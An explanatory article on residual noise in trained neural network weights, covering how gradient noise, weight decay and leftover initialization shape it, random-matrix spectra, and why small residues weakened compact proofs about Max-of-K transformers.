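# Where residual noise in trained neural network weights comes from, and whether it matters

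## Residual noise and how training could leave it behind

Residual noise, or residue, is what remains of a trained neural network's weights after a researcher subtracts everything that an explanation of the network accounts for. The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to read a network's weights as an algorithm a person could follow. These readings are nearly always approximate. A researcher finds that a matrix of weights mostly does one simple thing, writes it down and subtracts it, and is left with small numbers that have no visible pattern.

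A proof about the network has to account for the leftover numbers in its weights, though someone who only wants to know roughly how the network works can usually ignore them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that even when the leftovers caused little measured error, their worst-case errors could add up to so much that a short proof guaranteed almost nothing. That made it worth asking where the leftover numbers come from and whether they do anything.

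### How training changes a matrix

A network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. In each layer a weight matrix turns one list into another: every output is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by one entry of the matrix. Real matrices have thousands or millions of entries, but four will do here. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Before training, a program fills its matrix with random values, called the initialization:

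$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 & -0.20 \\ 0.10 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}$$

The initial weights are random because units that started out identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. Suppose the task requires both outputs to equal the sum of the two inputs, so the ideal matrix has a 1 in every position.

Training moves the matrix towards that ideal in small steps. At each step the program runs a batch of training examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then works out the gradient $g$, which gives for every entry how fast the loss rises when the entry rises, and moves each entry the other way:

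$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha g$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a gradient of −1.0 in the top left corner, that entry goes from 0.30 to 0.40. But −1.0 is the average over all the training data, and each update uses only a batch. If the batch averages −1.2, the entry becomes 0.42. The extra 0.02 is gradient noise. In the form of the update used in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (Aarts, Lucini and Park, 2024), the typical size of this error is proportional to $\alpha/\sqrt{|\mathcal{B}|}$, where $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of examples in the batch, so a batch four times as large halves the error.

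Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the data. At 0.1% per step, a weight of 0.42 becomes 0.4196 after one step. Over many thousands of steps, decay gradually removes any part of a weight that the gradient does not keep restoring, including what is left of its initial value.

Nothing in this procedure marks the moment when a matrix is finished. Somebody picks a stopping point. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, stopped after 100 passes through their training images, by which time their networks classified every one of those images correctly. Say that the toy matrix has by then reached

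$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.06 & 0.96 \\ 1.02 & 1.08 \end{pmatrix}$$

### The residue depends on the explanation

The natural explanation of this matrix is "it adds its two inputs", which corresponds to a matrix $E$ of ones. Subtracting it gives the residue:

$$R = W - E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.06 & -0.04 \\ 0.02 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}$$

By definition, the residual noise is just the final weights minus the explained part. The example is contrived so that each of these four small numbers is exactly one fifth of the starting value in the same position. Noticing this pattern requires a copy of $W_0$, because it isn't visible in the final matrix alone.

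If the explanation changes slightly, to "it adds its two inputs and multiplies the sum by 1.03", the residue becomes 0.03, −0.07, −0.01 and 0.05. This residue is smaller overall, so the explanation is better in that sense, but the residue is no longer proportional to the starting values. Simply listing the four entries would leave no residue but explain nothing. An explanation has to be shorter than the matrix it describes, and the size of a residue means little unless we know how short the explanation was.

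The same thing happens in real language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the matrices of a small model (67 million parameters, four layers) into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The leftover, $\Delta$, is the original matrix minus the sum of its pieces. Running the model without $\Delta$ raised its loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but the original model had already reached that loss after about 82% of its training compute. By this measure, removing $\Delta$ is equivalent to skipping the last 18% of training compute.

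Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, then applied the same subtraction to the same model, but looked only for the parts that process CSS, the code that styles web pages. They found 1,638 pieces, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition. Their $\Delta$ therefore contains whatever the model uses for English or Python but not for CSS. Without it, the model still predicted CSS tolerably, but on English text it tended to predict only the word "the". This leftover is clearly not noise, and it differs from the one in the full decomposition only because the explanation is narrower, since the weights are identical.

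That case is easy because the omission was deliberate, but an omission is harder to notice when researchers believe their explanation is complete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described the inputs and outputs of the network's nonlinear layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. The paper shows that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. For most neurons, a single wave frequency explains more than 96% of the variance of the input. But the network also uses secondary frequencies, at twice the main ones, to compensate for inputs on which its main method fails. An explanation limited to the main frequencies would have left this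 correction in the residual few percent, which people tend to dismiss as noise.

So the word "noise" may describe the researcher's knowledge rather than the weights. Gross and colleagues allow for this when they write of components that "appear to us as 'noise'". The stronger claim is that a residue is structureless, meaning that it has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, or a tighter bound, than treating its entries as random. Subtraction produces a residue but doesn't show that it is structureless. That is a hypothesis, and failing to see a pattern is weak evidence for it.

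### Singular values and the random bulk

The entries of a large matrix are hard to interpret directly, so researchers mostly look at its singular values. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by some factor. Those factors, listed from largest to smallest, are the singular values. The toy matrix $W$ has singular values 2.06 and 0.08, so it roughly doubles vectors in the direction where the two inputs agree and shrinks vectors in the direction where they differ almost to zero. The ideal matrix of ones has singular values 2 and 0.

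The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. It is 2.06 for $W$ and 0.11 for the residue $R$. Including the factor of 1.03 in the explanation reduces the residue's norm to 0.09.

A norm does not tell anyone how the total is spread out, and for a residue the spread matters a great deal. Consider a matrix of 400 rows and 100 columns whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. Its Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt{40{,}000 \times 0.0025} = 10$. A matrix with the same norm that consisted of one pattern could stretch a single input by a factor of 10. The random matrix spreads its total over a hundred singular values, and the Marchenko-Pastur law describes how. For an $n \times m$ matrix with $m \le n$ and independent entries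 of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the squared singular values $x$ fall between two edges,

$$x_\pm = n\sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\right)^2,$$

and between them follow the density

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2 m x}\sqrt{(x_+ - x)(x - x_-)}.$$

In the 400 by 100 case, $n\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\sqrt{m/n} = 0.5$, so the edges are 0.25 and 2.25, and the singular values themselves run from 0.5 to 1.5. The law is exact only in the limit of large matrices, so in a finite matrix some values can fall slightly outside the edges. This matrix therefore can't lengthen any input vector by much more than half.

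Trained matrices look surprisingly like this. Thamm and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons to sort small photographs into ten classes. At initialization, the matrix they examined followed the law without any fitted parameters. After training, most of its singular values still formed a hump of much the same shape, called the bulk, with some larger values above it. For the trained matrix, they fitted the upper edge and the variance and set the lower edge at the smallest observed singular value, so this match is less strict than the one at initialization. The gaps between neighbouring singular values are better evidence, because they agreed with a prediction for random matrices that has no free parameters. How closely a trained matrix follows the law also varies, even within one network. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*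 (2026), two matrices from the same trained image model have bulk fractions of 73% and 99.73%, and the law fits the first badly.

Singular values beyond the edge of the Marchenko-Pastur range reflect learned patterns. In the theory of *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), these outliers leave the bulk as updates accumulate, each when its learned signal becomes strong enough. A weak pattern never leaves the bulk, so the values inside the range can include learned structure as well as noise. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices based on Random Matrix Theory* (2025) treats them all as noise, which may be fine for compressing a network but doesn't establish that the residue is structureless.

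*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the threshold in terms of variance: a pattern produces an outlier only if the variance along its direction, including noise, exceeds $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{c})$, where $c$ is the ratio of the matrix's short side to its long side. For the 400 by 100 matrix, the pattern's own singular value must therefore exceed about 0.71. Adding a pattern with a singular value of 2 produces an outlier near 2.3. A pattern with a singular value of 0.5 produces nothing beyond the edge of the bulk, so it looks like everything else there.

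### Origin and effect are separate questions

A random part of a network's weights may still affect what the network does, and the network may not need everything that training produced, though people often assume otherwise.

*Algorithmic capabilities of random transformers* (2024) reports that transformers with random weights already have some capabilities and need to learn only how to encode their inputs. The trained layers around a leftover piece of initialization might therefore rely on it.

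Training can also produce harmful weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Transformer Circuits Thread, gives the example of a strong connection from the word fragment "IN" to the fragment "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection changes the model's prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It exists because the model passes many connections through only 256 dimensions, so creating the wanted ones also creates unwanted ones. These by-products are usually called interference weights.

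Weights could be structureless in the strict sense and still be indispensable, as a thought experiment from Thamm and colleagues illustrates. A student network learns to copy a teacher network whose weights are random. If the student has the same architecture and copies the teacher perfectly, random matrix theory finds no trace of learning in the student's weights, even though training set all of them and the student's behaviour depends on them.

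They also saw a milder version of this in practice. In one of their networks, the weights barely moved during training, and the singular values of the second hidden layer kept almost exactly the shape they had at the start. When they restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. They take this as a sign that the layer held little information. Still, a drop of eight points on a ten-class task is a real effect, and it came from a change too small for their tests to detect in the full matrix. Their remedy is to test the difference between the final and initial weights instead, which is possible only if the initial weights were saved.

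The inference also fails in the other direction. If deleting a residue doesn't change accuracy, the residue may be left over from initialization, or it may be gradient noise or interference that other parts of the network outweigh. The deletion doesn't show which.

As for origin, there are four main accounts, and each could explain the 0.06 in the top left corner of the toy residue:

- It may be what remains of the initial 0.30, because training ended before decay had erased it.
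- It may be a remnant of memorized answers, if the network went through grokking (a sudden gain in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data) and training stopped before weight decay had finished the cleanup that follows.
- It may be the accumulated error of many batches, which finite training with a finite learning rate never averages away.
- Or it may belong to something the network learned that only looks random, as in the networks of *A tale of three theories*, a forum post from January 2026, where interference forces a large-scale learned arrangement into an irregular shape.

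All four could contribute to the same entry, in which case the sensible question is how much each one adds.

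## How small residues weakened proofs about a Max-of-K transformer

Residues became a practical problem on a deliberately easy task. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task they call Max-of-K (here K = 4). Each network has one layer with a single attention head, and stores every number as a list of 32 values. Training took 3,000 steps and covered 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. A computer can run one of these networks on all 16.8 million sequences in about a minute, and the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average. Because they could compute the true accuracy this way, Gross and colleagues could measure exactly how far below it each proof's guaranteed minimum fell.

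### How the networks find the largest number

A transformer handles its input as tokens, which here are the 64 possible numbers. An embedding matrix turns each token into a list of 32 values. The attention head gives each of the four positions a score, which depends mainly on the token at that position (the key) and the last token in the sequence (the query). The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The head uses the weights to average what the four tokens supply, and further matrices turn that average into 64 output scores, one for each possible number. The network's answer is the number with the highest output score.

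Multiplying the relevant weight matrices together gives a single 64 by 64 matrix of attention scores, with a row for every query and a column for every key:

$$A = E_q\,Q\,K^{\top}\bar{E}^{\top}$$

Here $E_q$ and $\bar{E}$ are versions of the embedding matrix with some position information added, and $Q$ and $K$ are 32 by 32 matrices. The network divides each entry of $A$ by $\sqrt{32}$ before applying softmax. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely (seed 123), the resulting score rises by about 1.2 for every step up in the key, almost regardless of the query. A 41 therefore gets about $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times the attention weight of a 40.

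Another product of matrices determines what a token adds to the outputs when the head attends to it. In seed 123, every number above 5 raises its own output more than any other output. The exceptions hardly matter, because fewer than one sequence in 10,000 has a maximum of 5 or less. The last token also affects the outputs through a direct path that bypasses the attention head, but this effect is about 20 times smaller than the typical effect of copying.

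The explanation is that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. This looks correct on inspection, but the weights also contain a good deal that the explanation doesn't cover.

### Proof as worst-case ablation

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the supposedly unimportant parts of a network with zeros, average values or values from other inputs, and checking whether the network still works. A proof has to hold for the worst possible replacement. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right output 5 points ahead of the next-highest one. If the unexplained part can shift that lead by at most 3 points, the answer is certainly right. But if the best available bound on the shift is 7 points, we have to count the input as a failure, even if the real shift is only 0.5.

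Gross described the form of these proofs to Filan (2025) in episode *40* of the podcast AXRP. A program computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a pen-and-paper theorem shows that the bound is valid for any weights. Gross and colleagues estimate a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations the program needs.

The longest proof is brute force, which runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, but the computation required grows very quickly with sequence length. For twenty numbers instead of four, it would need about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation, because it is true by definition.

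An explanation of how the network works lets one calculation cover many inputs. Gross and colleagues call one of their proofs cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It checks only sequences made from at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last and one other. Since attention takes weighted averages, they showed that correct answers on the right set of these simple sequences guarantee correct answers on more varied ones. For networks trained to find the largest of twenty numbers, this proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average and ran in under two minutes.

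To shorten the proofs further, the researchers had to avoid looping over three tokens at once, and wanted to avoid multiplying out the large matrices. The residue caused trouble when they tried to skip the multiplications.

### The residue of the attention matrix

The attention matrix $A$ seems well suited to a shortcut. Across the 151 networks, its largest singular value averages about 7,800 and its second largest about 13, so almost all of $A$ is one simple pattern, in which the score depends on the size of the key.

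But a proof can't simply assert this. It has to start from the four factors, because those are what the network stores. Gross and colleagues removed the two leading components from each embedding matrix, and one each from $Q$ and $K$. Expanding the product then gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$ terms. Of these, 35 contain at least one of the simple components, which makes them cheap to calculate exactly. The other term is the product of the four remainders:

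$$R = E_q^{\perp}\,Q^{\perp}\,(K^{\perp})^{\top}(\bar{E}^{\perp})^{\top}$$

This is the residue of the attention matrix. The entries of the four remainders are roughly normally distributed, and plots of their singular components look like noise.

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of softmax, so only differences within a row of $R$ can affect attention. The largest such difference averages 1.99, while one step in the key changes an entry of $A$ by about 6.9 in seed 123 (1.22 times $\sqrt{32}$). At least on a typical pair, the residue is therefore too small to make the network attend more to a number than to the one just above it.

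Finding the 1.99 requires multiplying the four remainders together, which the short proof was supposed to avoid, so Gross and colleagues tried several ways to bound that number instead. The last column below converts each result into steps of the key, using the 6.9 from seed 123.

| Method | Largest row difference of $R$ | In steps of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1.99 | 0.3 |
| Top singular value of $R$ | 11.8 | 1.7 |
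| Top singular values of the four factors | 46.8 | 6.8 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors | 2,670 | 387 |
| Row differences, some factors multiplied (seed 123) | 7.94 | 1.2 |
| Row differences, all factors separate (seed 123) | 97.06 | 14 |

The smallest and largest numbers are only 63 steps apart, so a bound of 387 steps is consistent with every ordering of the keys and gives no useful information about where the network attends.

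### Why the bounds are so much larger than the residue

The top singular value of $R$ averages 8.4. Comparing two keys means multiplying $R$ by a vector with a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so two entries in the same row can differ by at most $8.4 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 12. $R$ would reach this limit only if its strongest direction were concentrated on one query and two keys. A matrix without much pattern spreads that direction over many tokens, so the bound is about six times too high. Computing the bound also requires the singular values of the whole product.

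Bounding the factors separately gives an even looser bound. The product of two matrices can't stretch a vector by more than the product of their top singular values, but it often stretches by much less. For example, if one matrix stretches by 3 from east to west and leaves north-south lengths alone, and a second does the reverse, together they stretch everything by 3, but the bound is 9. For the four remainders, the top singular values are 3.79, 1.53, 1.51 and 3.78, which multiply to about 33, compared with 8.4 for the actual product. The bound would be exact only if the output each matrix stretches most lined up with the direction the next matrix stretches most. Nothing suggests that the remainders line up like this, but the proof can't rule it out without much more computation.

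The Frobenius norm takes much less compute, because it only needs one pass over the entries. Gross and colleagues knew of no better bound on the top singular value that one can verify, even in the worst case, in less time than a full singular value decomposition. But the Frobenius norm counts all the singular values as if they acted in the same direction, so it overestimates the top singular value of each factor, giving 2.6 to 2.9 times the true value. One such error would be tolerable, but four multiply to 57, and $57 \times 47$ is roughly the 2,670 in the table. The Frobenius norm of $R$ itself would give a bound of only about 19, so nearly all the looseness comes from bounding the factors before combining them.

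The row-difference method was designed for the quantity that actually matters. For a product of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, it uses the inequality

$$\max_{r,i,j}\big[(XY)_{ri}-(XY)_{rj}\big] \le \max_r \sum_k |X_{rk}|\,\max_{i,j}\,(Y_{ki}-Y_{kj})$$

The method multiplies the largest difference within each row of $Y$ by the absolute value of the matching entry of $X$, then adds up the results. Ignoring the signs of $X$ reduces the computation needed but makes the bound less accurate. If $X$ is the single row (1, −1) and both rows of $Y$ are (2, 0), the two contributions cancel and the true difference is 0, but the bound is 4. The method also uses the worst pair of columns for each row of $Y$ separately, although the real calculation has to use the same pair for every row.

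With some of the factors already multiplied together, this gave 7.94 for seed 123, whose true value is just under 1.85. Removing a second component from $Q$ and $K$ as well lowered the bound to 5.67. Keeping all four factors separate raised it to 97, because cancellations are then ignored at every multiplication. A sum of 32 terms with random signs is typically about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, times the size of one term, whereas the sum of their absolute values is about 32 times that size, so it isn't surprising that ignoring cancellations repeatedly makes the bound much looser.

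### What was left of the guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network. The bounds below are averages from the December 2024 revision of their paper, and several are lower than those they first announced that June.

| What the proof avoids multiplying out | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (brute force on every input) | 0.9992 |
| Attention matrix, with some factors multiplied | 0.675 |
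| Direct path | 0.633 |
| Attention matrix (some factors multiplied) and direct path | 0.610 |
| Attention matrix, with all factors separate | 0.316 |
| Attention matrix (all factors separate) and direct path | 0.283 |

These figures already include the row-difference method. Using singular values alone on the attention residue cut the guarantee from 0.675 to 0.284. Using them alone on the direct path, which barely affects the network's answers, gave a guarantee of about 0.0000034, equivalent to correct answers on about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

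The residue explains only part of the fall from 0.9992. The causes are easier to separate in the corresponding results for networks trained on five numbers, where brute force gives 0.999 and the cubic proof gives 0.941. Restricting the proof to two tokens at a time lowers the guarantee to 0.705, even when every matrix is multiplied out in full. Bounding the attention residue with some factors multiplied lowers it only another two points, to 0.682. The cruder method of keeping all the factors apart lowers it to 0.354, about 35 points below 0.705.

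The fall to 0.705 has other causes. When the two largest numbers in a sequence are close together, the smaller one still gets a substantial share of the attention, so the output depends on the details of what it contributes. A proof that handles two tokens at a time can't account for those details, so it counts many such sequences as failures. In the four-number case, this excludes about 6.9% of all sequences before any other loss.

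Considering quantities separately also allows combinations that can't occur. Suppose one part of the network adds $k(y)$ to an output and another subtracts the same $k(y)$, where $y$ is a token. The sum is always zero, but taking the worst case of each part separately lets $y$ be two different tokens. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one part to the other before taking worst cases. Without this step, the five-number guarantee would drop from 0.705 to 0.405.

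The shorter proofs save very little work with a vocabulary of only 64. All the strategies in the table apart from brute force need between about $2^{21}$ and $2^{22}$ operations, partly because none of them avoids multiplying out the matrices that copy the chosen number. The savings matter more as the vocabulary grows, because multiplying out $A$ takes time proportional to the width of the network times the square of the vocabulary size, while bounding it from its separate factors takes time proportional to the width times the vocabulary size.

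### A poor explanation, or no short proof?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge mechanistic interpretability, treats proofs of this kind as a general way to grade explanations. It measures an explanation's accuracy by how tight the bound is and its simplicity by how short the proof is. By that standard, an explanation that guarantees 28% accuracy for a network that is right 99.92% of the time gets a poor grade. Gross and colleagues partly accept this, and write that weak bounds suggest gaps in their understanding of the network.

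There is some evidence that the grade measures something real, since networks whose attention matrix was closer to a single pattern tended to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same kind. The effect is modest. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted line predicts a guarantee about 2.6 points higher for a network one standard deviation closer to a single pattern.

The other possibility is that the explanation leaves out nothing important, but what remains to be proved has no short proof. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-understandable reason why random errors don't compound. Gross gave Filan a simple example. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but establishing how close a particular set comes requires comparing every pair, which takes about half a million comparisons for a thousand vectors.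 Doing this much faster for random vectors would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

If that is right, better interpretability wouldn't fix these proofs, because there would be nothing more to interpret. Gross's seminar slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, list unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck. One alternative is to settle for average-case estimates. ARC supported the Max-of-K work, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* connects that work to ARC's search for a different kind of mathematical explanation.

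### Replacing the residue with random numbers

If the remainders are noise, replacing them with other noise should change nothing. Gross and colleagues tested this for seed 123. They replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values, drawn either from the existing entries without replacement or from a normal distribution, and multiplied the new matrices together. Over 100 samples, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The network's value, just under 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher.

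So the residue is not quite random, because its larger errors cluster at large queries and large keys. When a reader suggested this kind of test, Gross attributed the larger errors to training on uniformly random sequences, which made large maxima matter much more than small ones. In a random sequence of four, the maximum is at least 48 about 68% of the time and below 16 only 0.4% of the time. We might expect the opposite pattern from frequency alone, since training should correct common cases best. The paper's appendix helps explain the pattern by adding that a large maximum is usually further from the next largest number, so a little noise does less harm. Gross and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and don't test it.

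By the strict definition, $R$ isn't structureless. But its pattern makes the largest row difference only about 1.4 times what chance would produce, while the factor-by-factor bounds were at least 20 times too high. Random remainders would have caused the same problem. Shuffling a matrix's entries doesn't change its Frobenius norm, so the bound of roughly 2,700 would have been the same.

This is good evidence that the weak guarantees came mostly from the method of proof, at least for the attention matrix in this one network. It is weaker evidence about the residue in general, because the test would have missed any pattern that didn't affect the largest row difference. Gross also mentioned very preliminary contrary results from networks trained on modular addition, where replacing the supposed noise with random values seemed to weaken the bounds about as steeply as worst-case proofs did. This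 suggests that much of the "noise" was behaviour nobody had explained yet. He thought that only a narrow range of explanations left a residue that was truly structureless but impossible to handle in a proof without a lot of computation.

The experiment doesn't establish where the four remainders came from. Leftover random initialization could produce nearly normal entries, but so could the sum of many small gradient errors. The clustering at large numbers is a slightly better clue. The initial weights were random, so they couldn't have depended on which numbers would usually be the maximum. If the clustering does reflect the training data, training must have shaped at least part of the residue. Training could have added errors where they were harmless, or removed initial noise where it did harm. Distinguishing between these would require comparing the trained weights with each network's initial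 weights.

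## The view that the residue is leftover initialization

Training starts from random numbers, so the simplest account of a random-looking residue is that it was there from the beginning. On this view, training adds what the task needs on top of the initial weights, and an explanation of what training added leaves the initial weights unexplained. A network's learning rate, weight decay and number of training steps determine how far decay could have shrunk the initial weights, so anyone who knows these settings can check part of this account with arithmetic.

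### How much decay leaves behind

AdamW, the usual training algorithm for transformers, does two things at each step. It shrinks every weight by the fraction $\alpha_t\lambda$, where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the decay setting. It also subtracts $\alpha_t u_t$, where $u_t$ is an average of recent gradients, rescaled separately for each entry:

$$W_t = (1-\alpha_t\lambda)\,W_{t-1} - \alpha_t u_t$$

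This is decoupled weight decay, so called because the shrinking doesn't depend on the gradient. After two steps the weights are

$$W_2 = (1-\alpha_2\lambda)(1-\alpha_1\lambda)\,W_0 - (1-\alpha_2\lambda)\,\alpha_1u_1 - \alpha_2u_2$$

The second step has shrunk everything that was already there, including the first update. Continuing to the last step $T$ gives

$$W_T = \rho\,W_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\alpha_t u_t, \qquad \rho = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\alpha_t\lambda)$$

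where $\rho_t$ is the same product taken only over the steps after $t$. The number $\rho$ is the retention factor, the fraction of the initial weights still present after all the decay steps. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, derived this formula to work out how long a language model remembers its training data.

When each step's shrinkage is small, $\rho$ is close to $e^{-\lambda\sum\alpha_t}$, where $\lambda\sum\alpha_t$ is the average learning rate times the decay setting times the number of steps. In the toy matrix from the first section, every entry of the residue was one fifth of its starting value. A retention factor of 0.2 would produce that residue if the updates added up to the ideal matrix. At 0.1% decay per step, reaching that factor would take about 1,600 steps.

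Subtracting an explanation $E$ from the final weights leaves $\rho W_0$ plus whatever part of the updates $E$ doesn't cover. The claim that the residue is leftover initialization amounts to saying that $\rho W_0$ is the larger of the two. How plausible this is depends enormously on the run:

| Run | Average learning rate | Decay setting | Steps | Exponent | Retention factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
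| Long modular-addition run | 0.001 | 1 | 40,000 | 40 | $4\times10^{-18}$ |
| Max-of-K run | 0.001 | 0.01 | 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Large language model | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.007 |

The settings in the first and last rows are typical of their kind. The middle row combines the 3,000 training steps used for the Max-of-K networks with PyTorch's default AdamW settings.

In the long modular-addition run, an initial weight of 0.3 would contribute about $10^{-18}$ to the final weight. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so this contribution is too small to change a weight of ordinary size. Any residue in such a network must have arisen during training.

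At the other extreme, decay at the Max-of-K run's settings would shrink the initial weights by only 3%. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, the setting would have to be about 1.5, or 150 times the default, to reduce the retention factor to 1% in 3,000 steps.

The residue of the attention matrix in those networks is a product of four remainders, so the part that comes purely from initial values scales with the fourth power of the retention factor. A factor of 0.97 preserves most of that part, since $0.97^4$ is about 0.89. With a factor of 0.2, the fourth power is 0.0016, so that part would almost vanish even though each matrix still contained a visible trace of its starting values.

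A high retention factor is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it, because the updates can also cancel the initial weights. The top left entry of the toy matrix went from 0.30 to 1.06. Without decay, the updates must have added 0.76, which is the required 1 minus 0.24. The gradient would then have removed that 0.24, four fifths of the initial value, because the error the initial value caused raised the loss. The final matrix would look the same whether decay or the gradient had removed it. But while decay works at the same rate in every direction, the gradient removes initial values only where they affect the loss, and it works slowly in flat directions, where changing the weights hardly changes the loss.

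### Training without decay, or with decay inside the gradient

Without weight decay, the retention factor is exactly 1, however long training lasts. The final weights are the initial weights plus the sum of the updates, so the initial values disappear only if the updates happen to cancel them. The leftover-initialization view is strongest in this setting, which includes the fully connected networks in which Thamm and colleagues found a random bulk.

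Many older recipes add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ to the loss instead of shrinking the weights directly. The penalty adds $\lambda W$ to the gradient. For plain gradient descent on batches, usually called SGD, this changes nothing, because

$$W - \alpha(g+\lambda W) = (1-\alpha\lambda)W - \alpha g$$

When the algorithm processes the gradient before using it, it matters whether weight decay is added to the gradient or applied to the weights separately. Momentum, for example, makes each update a running sum of past gradients. With a momentum of 0.9, every gradient eventually counts about ten times, and so does any decay term inside it. Two papers could therefore report identical settings for networks that keep very different amounts of their initialization. With 62,500 steps, an average learning rate of 0.05 and a decay setting of 0.0005, 21% of each initial weight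 remains if the decay stays outside the momentum (an exponent of about 1.6), but less than a millionth remains if it goes through the momentum (an exponent of about 16).

Without AdamW's decoupled decay, Adam has no single retention factor. It divides each entry's gradient, including the decay term from the penalty, by the typical size of that entry's recent gradients, so entries with large gradients decay slowly and entries with small gradients decay fast. If the data has no effect on a weight, the penalty is its only source of gradient. Adam rescales that gradient to a step of about $\alpha$, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so at a learning rate of 0.001 a weight of 0.3 would reach zero within a few hundred steps. A penalty inside Adam therefore removes the initial values of weights that the data doesn't affect, which is where we would otherwise expect those values to last longest.

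### Large language models

Bordt and colleagues calculated the products $\rho_t$ for three language models, using each run's learning rates and decay setting. In a model with 124 million parameters that they trained themselves, even the initial weights hadn't fully decayed by the end of training. In OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to practically nothing. The same was true of the first 10% in Meta's Llama 3 405B, assuming a decay setting of 0.1.

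The initial weights are older than every update, so they have gone through every shrinking step, and $\rho$ can't be larger than any $\rho_t$. If the updates from the first 40% of a run have vanished, so have the initial weights. Initial values therefore can't make up a noticeable part of any residue in OLMo-7B.

These results come from calculations based on training settings, not from inspecting the weight matrices. They are therefore easy to obtain and as reliable as the settings, so the figure for Llama 3 is less certain. Large models lose their initial weights because developers train them for a very long time, not because of their size, which does not appear in the exponent. A large model trained briefly with little weight decay would keep most of its initial weights.

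Leftover initialization is a plausible explanation for the residue in small research networks trained for a few thousand steps, including the Max-of-K transformers, but a poor one for the residue after long runs with strong weight decay. A researcher who finds that the residue in a small, briefly trained network is mostly initialization can't assume the same of a commercial language model.

### What the singular values can show

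The best-known evidence for leftover initialization comes from singular values. Thamm and colleagues concluded that their trained matrices consist of "a random bulk from initialization" plus a small number of learned patterns. They based this on the bulk's shape and on its fitted variance and edges, which stayed close to their values before training, as expected if the initial weights remain at full strength. A retention factor of 0.2 would have made the leftover bulk five times narrower.

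They also looked at the singular vectors, the directions that go with the singular values. In a random matrix, the entries of each singular vector follow a normal distribution. Most vectors in the trained matrices were consistent with this, and the clearest exceptions belonged to the largest singular values. Results were similar for the large image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19.

An earlier version of the same picture is in Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. They wrote a trained matrix as

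$$W \simeq W^{\text{rand}} + \Delta^{\text{sig}}$$

with one term for noise and one for signal. In small or old networks such as LeNet5, a 1990s reader of handwritten digits, this worked well: a random bulk with a few larger values standing clear of it. In AlexNet and nearly every other large network they examined, it didn't. The values trailed off gradually into a long tail, and no particular size separated noise from signal.

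This is a problem for the account, at least in large networks. Initial weights that have shrunk by a constant factor still follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, only with a smaller variance, and adding a few learned patterns leaves most of the bulk unchanged. If the law no longer fits the spectrum at all, training must have reshaped the bulk too, so the matrix can't be leftover initialization plus a few patterns. Martin and Mahoney could control this reshaping through the batch size. Reducing it from 500 to 2 moved the spectra of one small network from almost random to long-tailed.

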